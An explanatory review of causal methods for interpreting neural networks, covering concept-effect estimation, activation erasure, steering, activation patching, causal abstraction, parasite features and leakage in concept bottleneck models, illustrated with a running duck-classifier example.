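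Bjøru and colleagues let the other concepts change. They took young women without makeup whom a classifier had labelled "not attractive" and estimated what share it would label "attractive" with makeup. The estimate was 41.0% when makeup could also change how pointed the nose and how arched the eyebrows looked, as their causal model allows, and 35.3% when those concepts stayed fixed. The larger figure depends on the arrows in the causal model. They used a language model to help choose the arrows' directions, and they concede that one arrow, from gender to smiling, is arguably not a true causal process. For a single photo, the direct effect does not depend on these arrows, because every other concept keeps its value.

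### What else does an edit change?

All these definitions assume that an edit changes only what it is supposed to. A generative model may violate this assumption because it learns what a concept looks like from photos that also contain other things, and it may change those things along with the concept. Suppose an image generator removes the duck from every photo that has one, but also replaces the water with grass in 30% of the lake photos. The duck classifier, which depends only on water, would predict a duck in 50% of the photos with ducks put in and 35% of the photos with ducks taken out. The measured effect would be 0.15, although the true CaCE is zero. The 0.15 correctly measures the edit's effect on the output, but that effect comes from replacing the water, not from removing the duck.

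Bjøru and colleagues discuss this problem in StarGAN, the image generator they used to edit faces. If "young" is the only concept in its vocabulary, StarGAN may learn to add grey hair whenever it makes someone look old. Adding "grey hair" to the vocabulary encourages the model during training to change the two separately, but this doesn't help with concepts outside the vocabulary. The researchers checked the results by looking at the images.

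Some of Bjøru and colleagues' measurements may still include side effects. Adding grey hair changed the classifier's answer from "young" to "old" for 58.0% of men and 18.1% of women. But the images with grey hair were of poorer quality, and they acknowledge that this may have contributed to a changed label in one example. Their generator also treats age as either young or old, so an edit meant to leave age alone can make a person on the borderline look younger.

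Goyal and colleagues knew that their autoencoder could confuse concepts in the same way, so they proposed two checks. In the first, the concept is the class label itself, which should have a large effect. In the second, it is a meaningless label assigned at random, which should have no effect. On the coloured digits, the autoencoder passed both, with an effect of 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2 for the class label and 0.003 for the random label. They say that failing a check is a bad sign but passing doesn't prove an estimate right. The faulty duck editor, for example, could pass both. It could pass the first because its edits change the output a great deal when the concept is what the classifier detects. It could pass the second because a random label isn't correlated with water or anything else, so the generator has nothing to confuse it with.

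Goyal and colleagues did not know the true effect for real faces, so they used StarGAN's edits of hair colour as an approximation. They tested a classifier that distinguishes men from women. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training data were blonde, the estimated effect was 0.523 with StarGAN and 0.513 or 0.585 with the autoencoder, depending on the method. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because two generators that learn from photos of blonde women could both make a face look more feminine when they make its hair blonde.

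Exact edits have a different limitation. Pasting an object into a bathroom changes only the pixels it covers, but the result may look unlike any real photo of that object in a bathroom. Goyal and colleagues therefore define CaCE relative to a particular process for generating images, in this case pasting. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues go further and argue that a change explains something only if the new combination of properties occurs naturally in the data. For example, telling a loan applicant that he would have got the loan with a negative number of late payments explains nothing, because no applicant can have a negative number.

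### Estimating effects without editing anything

An outside auditor may have a company's predictions and a description of each input, but no way to edit the inputs and rerun the model. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2025) look for the causes of a model's predictions in this kind of data. They use the predictions and features that people have marked on each image, such as the shape of a bird's wing. They allow for the possibility that important features were left unmarked, and that these may be confounders.

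One approach uses an existing algorithm called Fast Causal Inference. It starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are statistically independent, either overall or among cases with the same values for some other variables. It then determines which directions the remaining links could have. A remaining link between a feature and the prediction can mean that the feature is a cause of the prediction, that it may be a cause, or that it is not a cause but shares a hidden cause with the prediction.

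A simulation shows how the algorithm can find a hidden confounder. The images contain circles, triangles, and horizontal and vertical bars. The classifier's output depends only on the bars, but horizontal bars make triangles more likely, so triangles correlate with the output too. Sani and colleagues left horizontal bars off the list of features. Circles also make triangles more likely, so they would correlate with the output if triangles affected it, but they are independent of it. The algorithm can therefore infer that triangles are not a cause and that something missing from the list affects both triangles and the output. It also correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause.

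The method needs several assumptions:

- The prediction does not cause any of the features, which is safe for photos.
- No feature is completely determined by another.
- Every independence in the data is there because a causal link is missing, and not because two effects happen to cancel. Researchers call this assumption faithfulness, a different sense of the word from a faithful explanation.

The job example shows how the last assumption can fail. If 60% of the women had degrees instead of 80%, the total effect of gender would be −0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0. Men and women would have the same average score, and a test that compares averages would find no connection. An algorithm that relied on this test would drop the link between gender and the score, even though the network lowers every woman's score.

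Sani and colleagues tried the method on two real networks, running the algorithm on 50 resampled datasets for each. For a network that sorts birds into nine groups, the algorithm most consistently identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as causes or possible causes of the predictions. For one that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, it most consistently identified collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lung and infiltration (a cloudy area in the lung). The X-ray findings are clinically plausible, but nobody knows the true causes of either network's predictions, and the X-ray data covered only 240 images. The method also does not estimate the size of an effect. But unlike methods that highlight important pixels, it can separate features in the same place, such as a wing's shape and pattern.

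Sani and colleagues take the marked features as given, but the rest of the picture can mislead annotators. Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) try to correct for this in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*. In the bird photos they studied, one annotator had marked a pelagic cormorant as definitely having a green back, apparently because of the light and reflections. Such errors create a correlation between the concept label and the scenery, so a network trained on the labels may learn to detect the scenery instead of the concept.

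The remedy uses an instrumental variable, an idea from economics for a variable that is related to the cause under study but not to the confounder. Here that variable is the bird's species. The method replaces each concept label with the average label for that species, trains a network to predict these averages from the images, and then predicts the species from the predicted concepts. The cormorant's score for a green back falls from 1 to 0.11, close to its species' average of 0.12. In simulations with known concepts, the ordinary method's bias did not disappear as the amount of data grew, and the corrected concepts were closer to the true ones. On the bird photos, the share of images with the right species among the network's top five guesses rose from 39.5% to 49.3%.

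This works only if the confounder is independent of the species. If photographers usually find one species among green leaves, averaging that species' labels won't remove the resulting error. Averaging also removes real differences within a species, such as those between males and females. The method corrects the concept labels but doesn't estimate a concept's effect on an existing network, though Bahadori and Heckerman suggest using the corrected labels to build the concept vectors for TCAV.

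## What does changing a concept inside the network establish?

An edit to a photo or a review may change more than the concept. A researcher who has a copy of the network can avoid this problem by leaving the input alone and editing the activations. She runs the network up to some layer, replaces the activations a with edited ones a′, runs the remaining layers g on both, and compares g(a′) with g(a). She knows exactly which numbers she changed, but she usually chose them using the associational methods described earlier, so she may not know whether they represent the concept.

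There are four common kinds of edit:

| Edit | Edited activations a′ |
|---|---|
| Erase a concept that a probe reads along direction w | a − (w·a / w·w) w |
| Add a multiple α of a concept vector v | a + αv |
| Copy part S of the activations from another input x′ | a, but with part S of a(x′) |
| Change feature i of a sparse autoencoder from fᵢ to c | a + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ |

### Erasing a concept

If a network relies on a concept, removing the concept from its activations should change its output. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests this as follows:

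1. Train a linear probe for the concept and remove the probe's direction w from the activations.
2. Train a new probe on what remains and remove its direction too. Repeat until no probe does better than guessing.
3. Compare the damage to the network's performance with the damage from removing equally many random directions.

Suppose the duck classifier's duck and water activations sit in a layer with thousands of others, and the classifier outputs "yes" when the water activation is above 0.5. The first probe reads the duck activation, and the researcher sets that activation to zero by removing the probe's direction. Water still predicts ducks with 90% accuracy, so the next probe reads the water activation, and the researcher removes that too. The classifier now outputs "no" for every photo, while removing two random directions has almost no effect. These results make it look as if the classifier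 depended on the duck concept, although its output depends only on the water activation.

LEACE, a method by Belrose and colleagues (2023), erases a concept in one step and changes the activations as little as possible. Let δ be the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, μ the overall average, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. For a concept that is either present or absent, the edit is

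a′ = a − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

After LEACE erases a concept, inputs with and without it have the same average activations, and no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess. For the duck classifier, the formula subtracts (duck − 0.5) × (1, 0.8). This sets the duck activation to 0.5 for every photo, but it also lowers the water activation by 0.4 in photos with ducks and raises it by 0.4 in the rest. The average score of duck photos falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Every photo stays on the same side of the threshold, so no answer changes, but anyone who measured the scores would conclude that ducks matter. Like amnesic probing, LEACE has to remove whatever predicts ducks, including water.

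CausaLM (Feder et al., 2021) changes a language model's weights instead of editing its activations directly. It continues the model's training with an extra output that learns to predict the concept, while the rest of the model is trained to make that prediction fail, a method called adversarial training. The estimated effect is the average difference between the predictions of a classifier built on the original model and those of one built on the altered model. Researchers can add another output that trains the model to keep a related concept readable. In the duck example, they could protect water this way if they thought of it, but ducks would then remain partly predictable.

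In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) report an erasure experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, as it added two-digit numbers. They had found a plane (a two-dimensional subspace) in the model's activations that seemed to represent the carry, the 1 added to the tens when the ones digits sum to more than 9. Erasing this plane reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while erasing random planes in the same layer left it at 99.12% on average. The model therefore seems to hardly need the plane, although the researchers add that language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

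### Adding a concept vector

Steering means adding a concept vector to the activations while the model runs. The vector is first multiplied by a number α, which sets the strength and can be negative. For example, the vector might be the average activations for prompts the model refuses minus the average for prompts it obeys. If the model then refuses more often as α grows, the researcher has found a way to control refusal. Joshi and colleagues cite Arditi and colleagues (2024), who succeeded in doing this, and Tan and colleagues (2024), who showed that steering along the direction of an accurate probe can fail to change behaviour reliably.

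Sutter, Yao and colleagues explored the carry plane in a similar way. They chose points spread evenly over it, moved the activations of a randomly chosen addition prompt to each point, and recorded how much the model's answer changed. The answer did not change in the region where the prompts naturally lie. Beyond that region, moving in one direction made the answer 10 too large, and moving in the opposite direction made it 10 too small. Llama can add almost perfectly without the plane, yet moving its activations far enough along the plane can change the sum by 10, the value of a carry.

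### Copying activations from another input

In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, the researcher runs the network on a "base" input and a "source" input, then runs the base again with some of its activations replaced by the source's. A post by the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, holds their sum in one particular neuron, and then adds the third. For the base input 1, 3, 5 the intermediate sum is 4, and for the source input 4, 5, 6 it is 9. If the hypothesis is right, copying that neuron's value from the source run into the base run should make the network output 9 + 5 = 14, and any other output counts against it.

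Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for the carry with the same kind of test. In one of their examples, the base is 27 + 64, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which has none. If copying a number from the source removes the carry and nothing else, the model should answer 81 instead of 91. In an earlier benchmark, a method that only rotates the space of activations before copying one coordinate had failed to find such a number in Llama. When the researchers also let the method stretch and skew a single plane, it learned a coordinate that controlled the tens digit much more reliably.

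### Switching a learned feature

A sparse autoencoder, the dictionary method described earlier, approximates the activations as b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant, fᵢ is the strength of feature i for the current input, and dᵢ is that feature's fixed direction. Subtracting fᵢdᵢ switches the feature off, and adding (c − fᵢ)dᵢ sets its strength to c. Both edits steer the activations along dᵢ by an amount that depends on the input.

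The dictionary is trained to give accurate reconstructions with few active features, and Joshi and colleagues point out that many different dictionaries can do this about equally well. One dictionary may have a separate feature for a concept that another spreads over several.

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested whether features control a specific piece of knowledge in GPT-2 small. They looked for a set of features that, when copied from one prompt to another, would change which country the model placed a city in but not which continent, or the reverse. Four publicly available autoencoders struggled to match a simple baseline of copying individual neurons. Joshi and colleagues hold up this evaluation as an example of careful wording.

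### From a successful edit to a mechanism

A successful edit supports only the conclusion that this change, at this layer, shifts the output on the inputs tested. In symbols, the average of g(a′) over those inputs differs from the average of g(a). Joshi and colleagues describe several ways researchers draw conclusions beyond this one.

One mistake is to treat a sufficient cause as a necessary one. An edit that produces a behaviour shows that the edited part can produce it, but the part is necessary only if the behaviour would disappear without it. The carry plane can change the sum, but the model adds well without it. If erasing a part has no effect, that part may still be able to produce the behaviour. Suppose a duck classifier outputs "yes" if either of two activations is on, one for water and one for reflections, and both are on in every lake photo. Erasing one changes nothing because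 the other is enough for a "yes". Joshi and colleagues recommend testing in both directions, by copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not, and then the other way round. They class necessity as a counterfactual claim because it concerns what would have happened on a particular input.

The same classifier shows why calling a group of components "the" mechanism is risky. A search for parts that can produce a "yes" might return the water activation or the reflection activation, depending on where it started. Joshi and colleagues note that such searches establish only that at least one suitable part exists. To show there is only one, a researcher has to rule out the alternatives.

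An edit can also control a model's behaviour through a variable that the model does not itself use. In a thought experiment by Sutter, Yao and colleagues, a language model correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". They add one neuron that registers whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but has no connection to any later layer, so the model behaves exactly as before. Yet copying activations from a sentence about a woman to a sentence about a man, along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that makes verbs plural, can make the verb plural, as if the model used gender to choose between "is" and "are".

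They found the same effect in Pythia-1b, an unmodified language model. They trained a map on an invented rule that "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". Copying the learned coordinate between sentences shifted the verb accordingly. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a "parasite feature". It combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. Similarly, one direction in the carry plane separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and the direction at right angles to it adds or subtracts 10. This explains why erasing the plane did so little. When they trained a map on the real rule that singular subjects take singular verbs, the two directions were not at right angles, and the sentences already lay in the regions that produced the correct verb.

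Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that a steering vector that makes a model more honest does not show that the model has an internal variable for honesty. They would want evidence that the vector works in other settings, has specific effects, and combines predictably with other edits.

### Unfamiliar activations and mixed concepts

Edits can push activations outside the range that real inputs produce. If a photo shows water but no duck, the duck classifier's activations are (0, 1). Adding the associational duck vector from earlier, (1, 0.8), gives (1, 1.8), but no photo has a water activation above 1. This simple classifier still outputs "yes", but in a large network, later layers may respond to such values in ways they never do in ordinary use, so the result may reveal little about how the network normally works.

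Researchers disagree about how much it matters if an edit moves activations outside their normal range. Makelov and colleagues (2024), whose work Sutter, Yao and colleagues review, described "interpretability illusions", which are edits that combine two directions in the activations. The first distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output, while the second, called dormant, affects the output but does not normally vary. Makelov and colleagues considered such edits unfaithful because the edits exploit a part of the activations that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. Grant and colleagues (2025) distinguish between harmless departures from the normal range and those that activate otherwise unused pathways.

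Copying activations is safer than adding a large vector because each copied value occurred on a real input, although the combination of values may still be new. Checking that the activations stay within their normal range does not rule out a parasite feature. As Sutter, Yao and colleagues explain, the model may often produce the edited activations, but for other inputs.

An edit may also move several concepts at once, as the duck vector (1, 0.8) does when it moves the water activation too. Joshi and colleagues describe a feature labelled "honesty". If the honest examples used to label it are more formal than the dishonest ones, "formality" would fit just as well. Examples that are honest but informal, or formal but dishonest, could distinguish the two labels.

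An edit that works on one set of inputs may fail on another. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's factual knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and steering vectors that are too strong or too weak for unfamiliar prompts. More trials on the original prompts would not reveal these failures.

### Causal abstraction

A stricter test compares a network with a complete hypothesis about how it works. The hypothesis takes the form of a small causal model whose variables are concepts. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe when such a model is a causal abstraction of a network. Let L be the network, H the concept-level model, and i an intervention on the network. A map τ translates the network's state into values for the concepts, and a map ω translates each intervention on the network into one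 on H. The requirement is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the matching intervention in the concept-level model. This must hold for every intervention the maps cover, so the test checks the effects of many edits and combinations of edits against predictions made in advance.

Their main example is a task with four objects. The answer is "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. A natural hypothesis has one variable for whether the first pair matches, one for whether the second pair does, and an output that compares them. In a small network they wrote by hand, one neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). The two neurons are equal only when the first two objects match, so together they can serve as the first variable.

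When each concept has its own group of neurons like this, the hypothesis is called a constructive abstraction. Agreement between the two models does not establish a constructive abstraction because, according to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), it does not show where the network represents each variable. Trained networks also tend to spread a concept over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues recount that earlier work on a network trained for the matching task found no suitable groups of neurons, but found the two variables after rotating the space of activations. Such a change of coordinates, called an alignment map, must be reversible so that researchers can edit a coordinate and convert the result back into activations.

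Since nobody can test every intervention, researchers usually measure interchange intervention accuracy. They copy the proposed variable from many source inputs into many base inputs and count how often the network's output matches the concept-level model's. As the Stanford AI Lab notes, a network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still score poorly on this test because it solves the task in some other way.

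### Can almost any network pass?

The result depends on which alignment maps the researchers allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if there are no restrictions, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network that satisfies five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
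- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and suitably arranged, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition means that the activations identify the input. A complicated enough map can therefore compute from them the answer that the algorithm would give after the swap, and the third condition ensures that some activations make the network give that answer. The map then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

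The researchers also tested networks that could not do the task, which the theorem does not cover. In one experiment, a language model reads that two people found something and that one of them gave it to someone, and it has to name the recipient. The hypothesised algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. The researchers used Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% for models of every size before training, when their parameters were still random. The two smallest models never learned the task, even when fully trained. In the matching task, the most complex map reached more than 80% on a network with random parameters.

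Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. In their view, an unrestricted map does show that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because it gives the researcher perfect control over the network in terms of the algorithm's variables. But they don't think every such implementation is explanatory. People who explain a network generally want to predict what it will do on new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures are alike in that both match or both don't, and the explanation is that she compares the pictures in each pair and then compares the results. She should then also succeed with a new kind of picture that she can tell apart, such as arrows pointing up and down. An alignment map that works only on the original pictures gives no reason to expect a network to generalize in this way.

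Sutter, Minder and colleagues had found evidence for this reply in their own experiment. Their non-linear map scored poorly when the test sentences used people's names that were not in the training sentences. They describe the perfect map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, fitting the particular cases rather than a general pattern. However, their learned maps did generalise to new test cases of the same kind, so an ordinary held-out test would not have exposed the problem.

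The other obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. Linear maps did not reach near-perfect accuracy on random language models, and during training their score rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot justify it formally. A linear map may also miss a concept that the network represents non-linearly. There is no agreed way to decide how complex a map to allow.

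Requiring the map to be linear does not entirely remove the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map can create a parasite feature whenever one direction separates the inputs by concept, another steers the output, and the inputs within each group lie close enough together. Under stricter conditions, even a rotation can create one.

The duck classifier shows how this works. The hypothesis to test is that it detects a duck and outputs "yes" if there is one. Copying only the duck activation from one photo to another never changes the output, so the hypothesis fails, as it should. But now describe the same activations with two new coordinates:

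p = duck, q = water − duck

This map is linear and reversible, since water = p + q. Copy p from the source photo and keep q from the base photo. The edited water activation is then

water′ = source duck + (base water − base duck)

If the researchers test only photos that the classifier gets right, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues did with their addition problems, water and duck are equal in every base photo. The bracket is then zero, so the output is "yes" exactly when the source photo has a duck. The new coordinate reads from the duck activation and writes to the water activation, so the hypothesis passes with 100% accuracy even though the classifier does not use its duck activation.

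Accuracy is 95% even with all the original photos included, because only one base photo in ten shows water without ducks or ducks without water, and the prediction is right in half of those cases. On the farm photos described earlier, where half show ducks and none show water, accuracy falls to 75%. To catch the error, a researcher could also change the duck activation alone, or test an edit on photos of ducks away from water.

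### How often do papers claim too much?

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often research papers use stronger causal language than their methods support. Their pilot study, published in February 2026, covered 186 claims from 50 papers about the insides of models. For each claim, they recorded the causal level the method could reach and the level the wording suggested. For example, they classed probing as associational and activation patching as interventional. They classed words such as "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual.

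Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%) could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The gap was one level for 41.1% of claims, typically because researchers had edited activations and then described a mechanism. It was two levels for 12.4%, as when researchers report a successful probe and conclude that the model "encodes" something. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain the gap.

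Language models did most of the annotation. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, made the original judgements under human oversight. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then classified the same claims using fixed instructions. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for the level of the claim. The second figure is below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model, and Opus 4.5 found a gap in 42% on its second attempt. Joshi and colleagues caution that even good agreement would not prove the models right, because the models were trained on much of the same text.

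The result also depends on how readers interpret ordinary scientific phrases. "The circuit" may mean only "the circuit we found", and the study scored "may encode" at the same level as "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims whose gap rested only on conventional wording, the overall rate fell to 47.0%. Their annotation guide treats "encodes" as counterfactual, but the checklist they offer to other researchers treats it as associational. A paper that says a model "encodes" a concept because a probe can read it would therefore have a gap of two levels under the guide and no gap under the checklist. Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measures how readers could interpret the wording and does not show that the underlying findings are unreliable.

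## What does editing the concepts of a concept bottleneck model show?

To edit a concept inside an ordinary network, a researcher first has to find the activations that represent it, and may pick the wrong ones. A concept bottleneck model makes this search unnecessary, because its developers decide before training which activation will represent each concept. The model predicts the concepts from the input, ĉ = g(x), then computes its output from those predictions alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). The idea is old, but *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) showed that modern networks can work this way with little or no loss of accuracy.

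They resized one layer of a network so that it had one unit per concept, and used labels supplied by people to train each unit to predict its concept. They compared three ways of training the two parts:

- **Independent.** Train g to predict the concepts, and separately train f on their true values.
- **Sequential.** Train g first, then train f on g's predictions.
- **Joint.** Train both at once to minimise the output error plus λ times the concept error.

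One task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to name the species in 11,788 photos of 200 kinds of bird, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. On the X-rays, the joint model's typical error was 0.418 grades, slightly better than an ordinary network's 0.441. On the birds, it was wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. The bottleneck also predicted the concepts more accurately than probes trained on an ordinary network. It got 3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9% for the probes.

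### Correcting a concept

If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur, she can correct the predicted value, and f then recomputes the grade. This is called test-time intervention. Koh and colleagues simulated it by filling in the true labels. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

This looks like a perfect intervention. The radiologist sets one concept to an exact value, the other predictions stay as they were, and the image has no other route to the output. Because the rest of the computation is unchanged, the result also answers a counterfactual question about this X-ray, such as whether the model would still have predicted severe arthritis if it had not predicted a narrow joint space. (Counterfactual concept bottleneck models, a later variant, work in the other direction and propose concept changes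 that would give a different output.)

Editing a concept shows how the network behaves rather than what would happen to the patient, as Koh and colleagues stress. In their example, a swollen knee is a good sign of arthritis, so correcting the model's prediction about swelling may make its arthritis grade more accurate, but making the knee swell would not cause arthritis.

Even as a statement about the network, the answer depends on whether the unit labelled "bone spur" represents only bone spurs. One of the jointly trained X-ray models, which used a very small λ of 0.01, became slightly less accurate when the researchers replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones.

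### Leakage

Setting a concept to its true value can make a correct output wrong. In an invented example, a model has to distinguish ducks, geese and hens using only the concept "webbed feet". Ducks and geese both have webbed feet, so the true values of the concept cannot separate them. But the predicted concept is a probability, and joint training might make it 0.99 for ducks, 0.8 for geese and 0.01 for hens. With a threshold of 0.5, every concept prediction is right, and f can still identify all three birds. If a user then sees webbed feet in a photo of a goose and sets the concept to 1, the output changes from "goose" to "duck".

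Researchers call it information leakage when a predicted concept carries information that its true value does not. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage using mutual information (I), which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Concepts-task leakage occurs when I(ĉ; y) is greater than I(c; y), meaning that the predicted concept ĉ gives more information about the label y than the true concept c does. If the three birds are equally common, the true value of "webbed feet" gives 0.92 bits of information about the species, while the predicted value gives all 1.58 bits needed to identify the species. Interconcept leakage occurs when the predicted concept gives more information about another concept than the true concept does.

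Parisini and colleagues demonstrated both kinds of leakage in models that had to predict "c₁ or c₂" from inputs with two binary concepts. They independently trained a "hard" bottleneck, which rounds each concept to 0 or 1 before f uses it, and its predictions for c₁ were mostly close to 0 or 1. In jointly trained models that passed on probabilities, the prediction for c₁ also varied with c₂ and with the label. With λ at 0.01, the distribution of predictions for c₁ looked more like the distribution of the label than that of c₁. They report that leakage scores strongly predict how well a model responds to corrections. They trace leakage to weak concept supervision, missing concepts, overly expressive representations of concepts and a poorly chosen f.

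The bird photos are especially prone to this. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that every training photo of a species has the same concept labels. A network could therefore recognise the species first and infer the wing colour from it, even when the wing is not visible. Like Koh and colleagues, they used a λ of only 0.01 for the birds, and they acknowledge that the results depend heavily on this choice.

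Measuring leakage is harder outside such small examples, because researchers have to estimate the mutual information. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of their estimates depended on the classifier they used. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) takes a simpler approach, predicting the label from the concepts least related to it, first using their true values and then the predicted ones. If the predicted values do better, they must contain information about the label that the true values lack.

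A low leakage score is not always a good sign. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task leakage of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.108 for a probabilistic variant and 0.002 for a design called ECBM, each from a single training run. But ECBM predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts did not need to carry extra information.

### Can leakage be harmless?

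*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because people rarely label every concept a task requires. With only 22 of the bird concepts, an independently trained bottleneck classified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A hybrid model, which adds 500 unlabelled activations to the bottleneck, reached 73.3% and predicted the 22 concepts about as well as the independent model.

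Correcting a hybrid model's concepts was thought to have little or no effect on its output, since f can rely on the unlabelled activations instead. To fix this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss that measures the output error when every labelled concept is set to its true value. After this training, the hybrid's accuracy rose as users corrected more concepts. Its final layer also gave weight to much the same concepts as the independent bottleneck's. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights were the same in both models, about as many as in two training runs of the independent bottleneck. Without the extra loss, the average was 2.0.

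He calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for the missing concepts and all the model's information about a labelled concept is in the part that a correction replaces. The goose model could meet both conditions by using one number for webbed feet and a second, unlabelled number to separate geese from ducks. It would then still predict "goose" after someone confirmed the webbed feet.

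However, the model's concepts still could not explain why the bird was a goose and not a duck. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this but says that if concepts are missing, those in a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either. This seems to confuse explaining why a bird is a goose with explaining why the model classifies it as one. A leak-free model may have too few concepts to identify the bird, but those concepts account for everything it outputs, including its mistakes. The hybrid's output also depends on 500 unnamed numbers, some of which might represent the background of the photo. Espinosa Zarlenga considers such shortcuts a legitimate worry but leaves them aside as a problem for all neural networks.

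How much this matters depends on the use. For sorting bird photos, a partial explanation seems acceptable if accuracy rises by 26 percentage points. Parisini and colleagues consider a medical case, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, although the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the predicted tumour grade also encodes the model's estimate of the spread, a doctor who corrects the grade unknowingly changes that estimate too.

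### When one concept affects another

Even without leakage, a standard bottleneck has another limitation, because its concepts feed directly into the output and not into each other. In the earlier job example, changing "man" to "woman" in the bottleneck would leave the predicted degree unchanged, so the edit would show only the direct effect of −0.1, not the total effect of +0.1. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, worry that if "smoker" and "cough" both feed into a diagnosis of lung cancer, someone might conclude that treating the cough would reduce the risk of cancer.

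Several recent designs therefore put a causal graph among the concepts. Changing one concept then changes those that depend on it.

In *Causal Concept Graph Models*, Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) learn the graph while training the network. Each concept, like the label, has an equation that predicts it from its parents in the graph and from an embedding, a list of numbers computed from the input. The embedding serves as the background variable. Training starts with a weight for every possible arrow, based on how well one label predicts another, then drops weak arrows and penalises loops. During training, the equations receive the true values of the parents, which prepares them for interventions. In another version, a causal discovery algorithm extracts the graph from the labels before training.

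On CelebA, a set of celebrity photos labelled with attributes such as "smiling", this model was 78.2% accurate across all the attributes, compared with 79.0% for a standard bottleneck. But Dominici and colleagues report that making seven corrections raised its accuracy on the uncorrected attributes by about 15 percentage points. In a standard bottleneck, correcting one concept cannot improve the prediction of another.

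They also tested whether a user could cut the connection between a cause and its effect by fixing every concept directly downstream of the cause. This reduced the causal concept effect to zero on all four of their datasets. In a standard bottleneck on CelebA, 98% of the effect remained, because each concept connects directly to the output.

Dominici and colleagues make clear that the learned graph describes the network's reasoning and need not match the world. A model may predict well even if it predicts smoking from lung cancer and heart attacks from smoking. Their examples show how arbitrary the arrows can be. In one learned graph, "attractive" helps determine "wearing lipstick". In one of their counterfactuals, putting lipstick on a woman makes her "attractive". A graph without loops cannot contain both arrows, so the two examples presumably come from different models.

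De Felice and colleagues want the graph to match real-world causal relations. They first run a causal discovery algorithm on the concept labels, which leaves the direction of some arrows open. For each of these arrows, they query a language model with access to relevant documents ten times, and the majority answer sets the arrow's direction or removes it. They tested this on simulated data with known graphs. On a protein-signalling network with 17 true arrows, the language model reduced the number of mistakes from 17 to 7. On a weather-forecasting network with 66 true arrows, it corrected none of the 22 mistakes.

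They then train the encoder and the equations together to predict the labels of all the concepts. Each equation is a weighted sum of the concept's parents, with weights that another network sets for each input. Corrections again improved the concepts downstream, with fewer interventions than in the other models they tried. In an experiment with coloured digits, odd digits were green in training and even digits were green in the test. At first, the colours misled all the models. But the language model had deleted the arrow between colour and oddness, and once the researchers supplied the correct digit, their model classified digits as odd or even correctly about 90% of the time, the largest improvement of any model.

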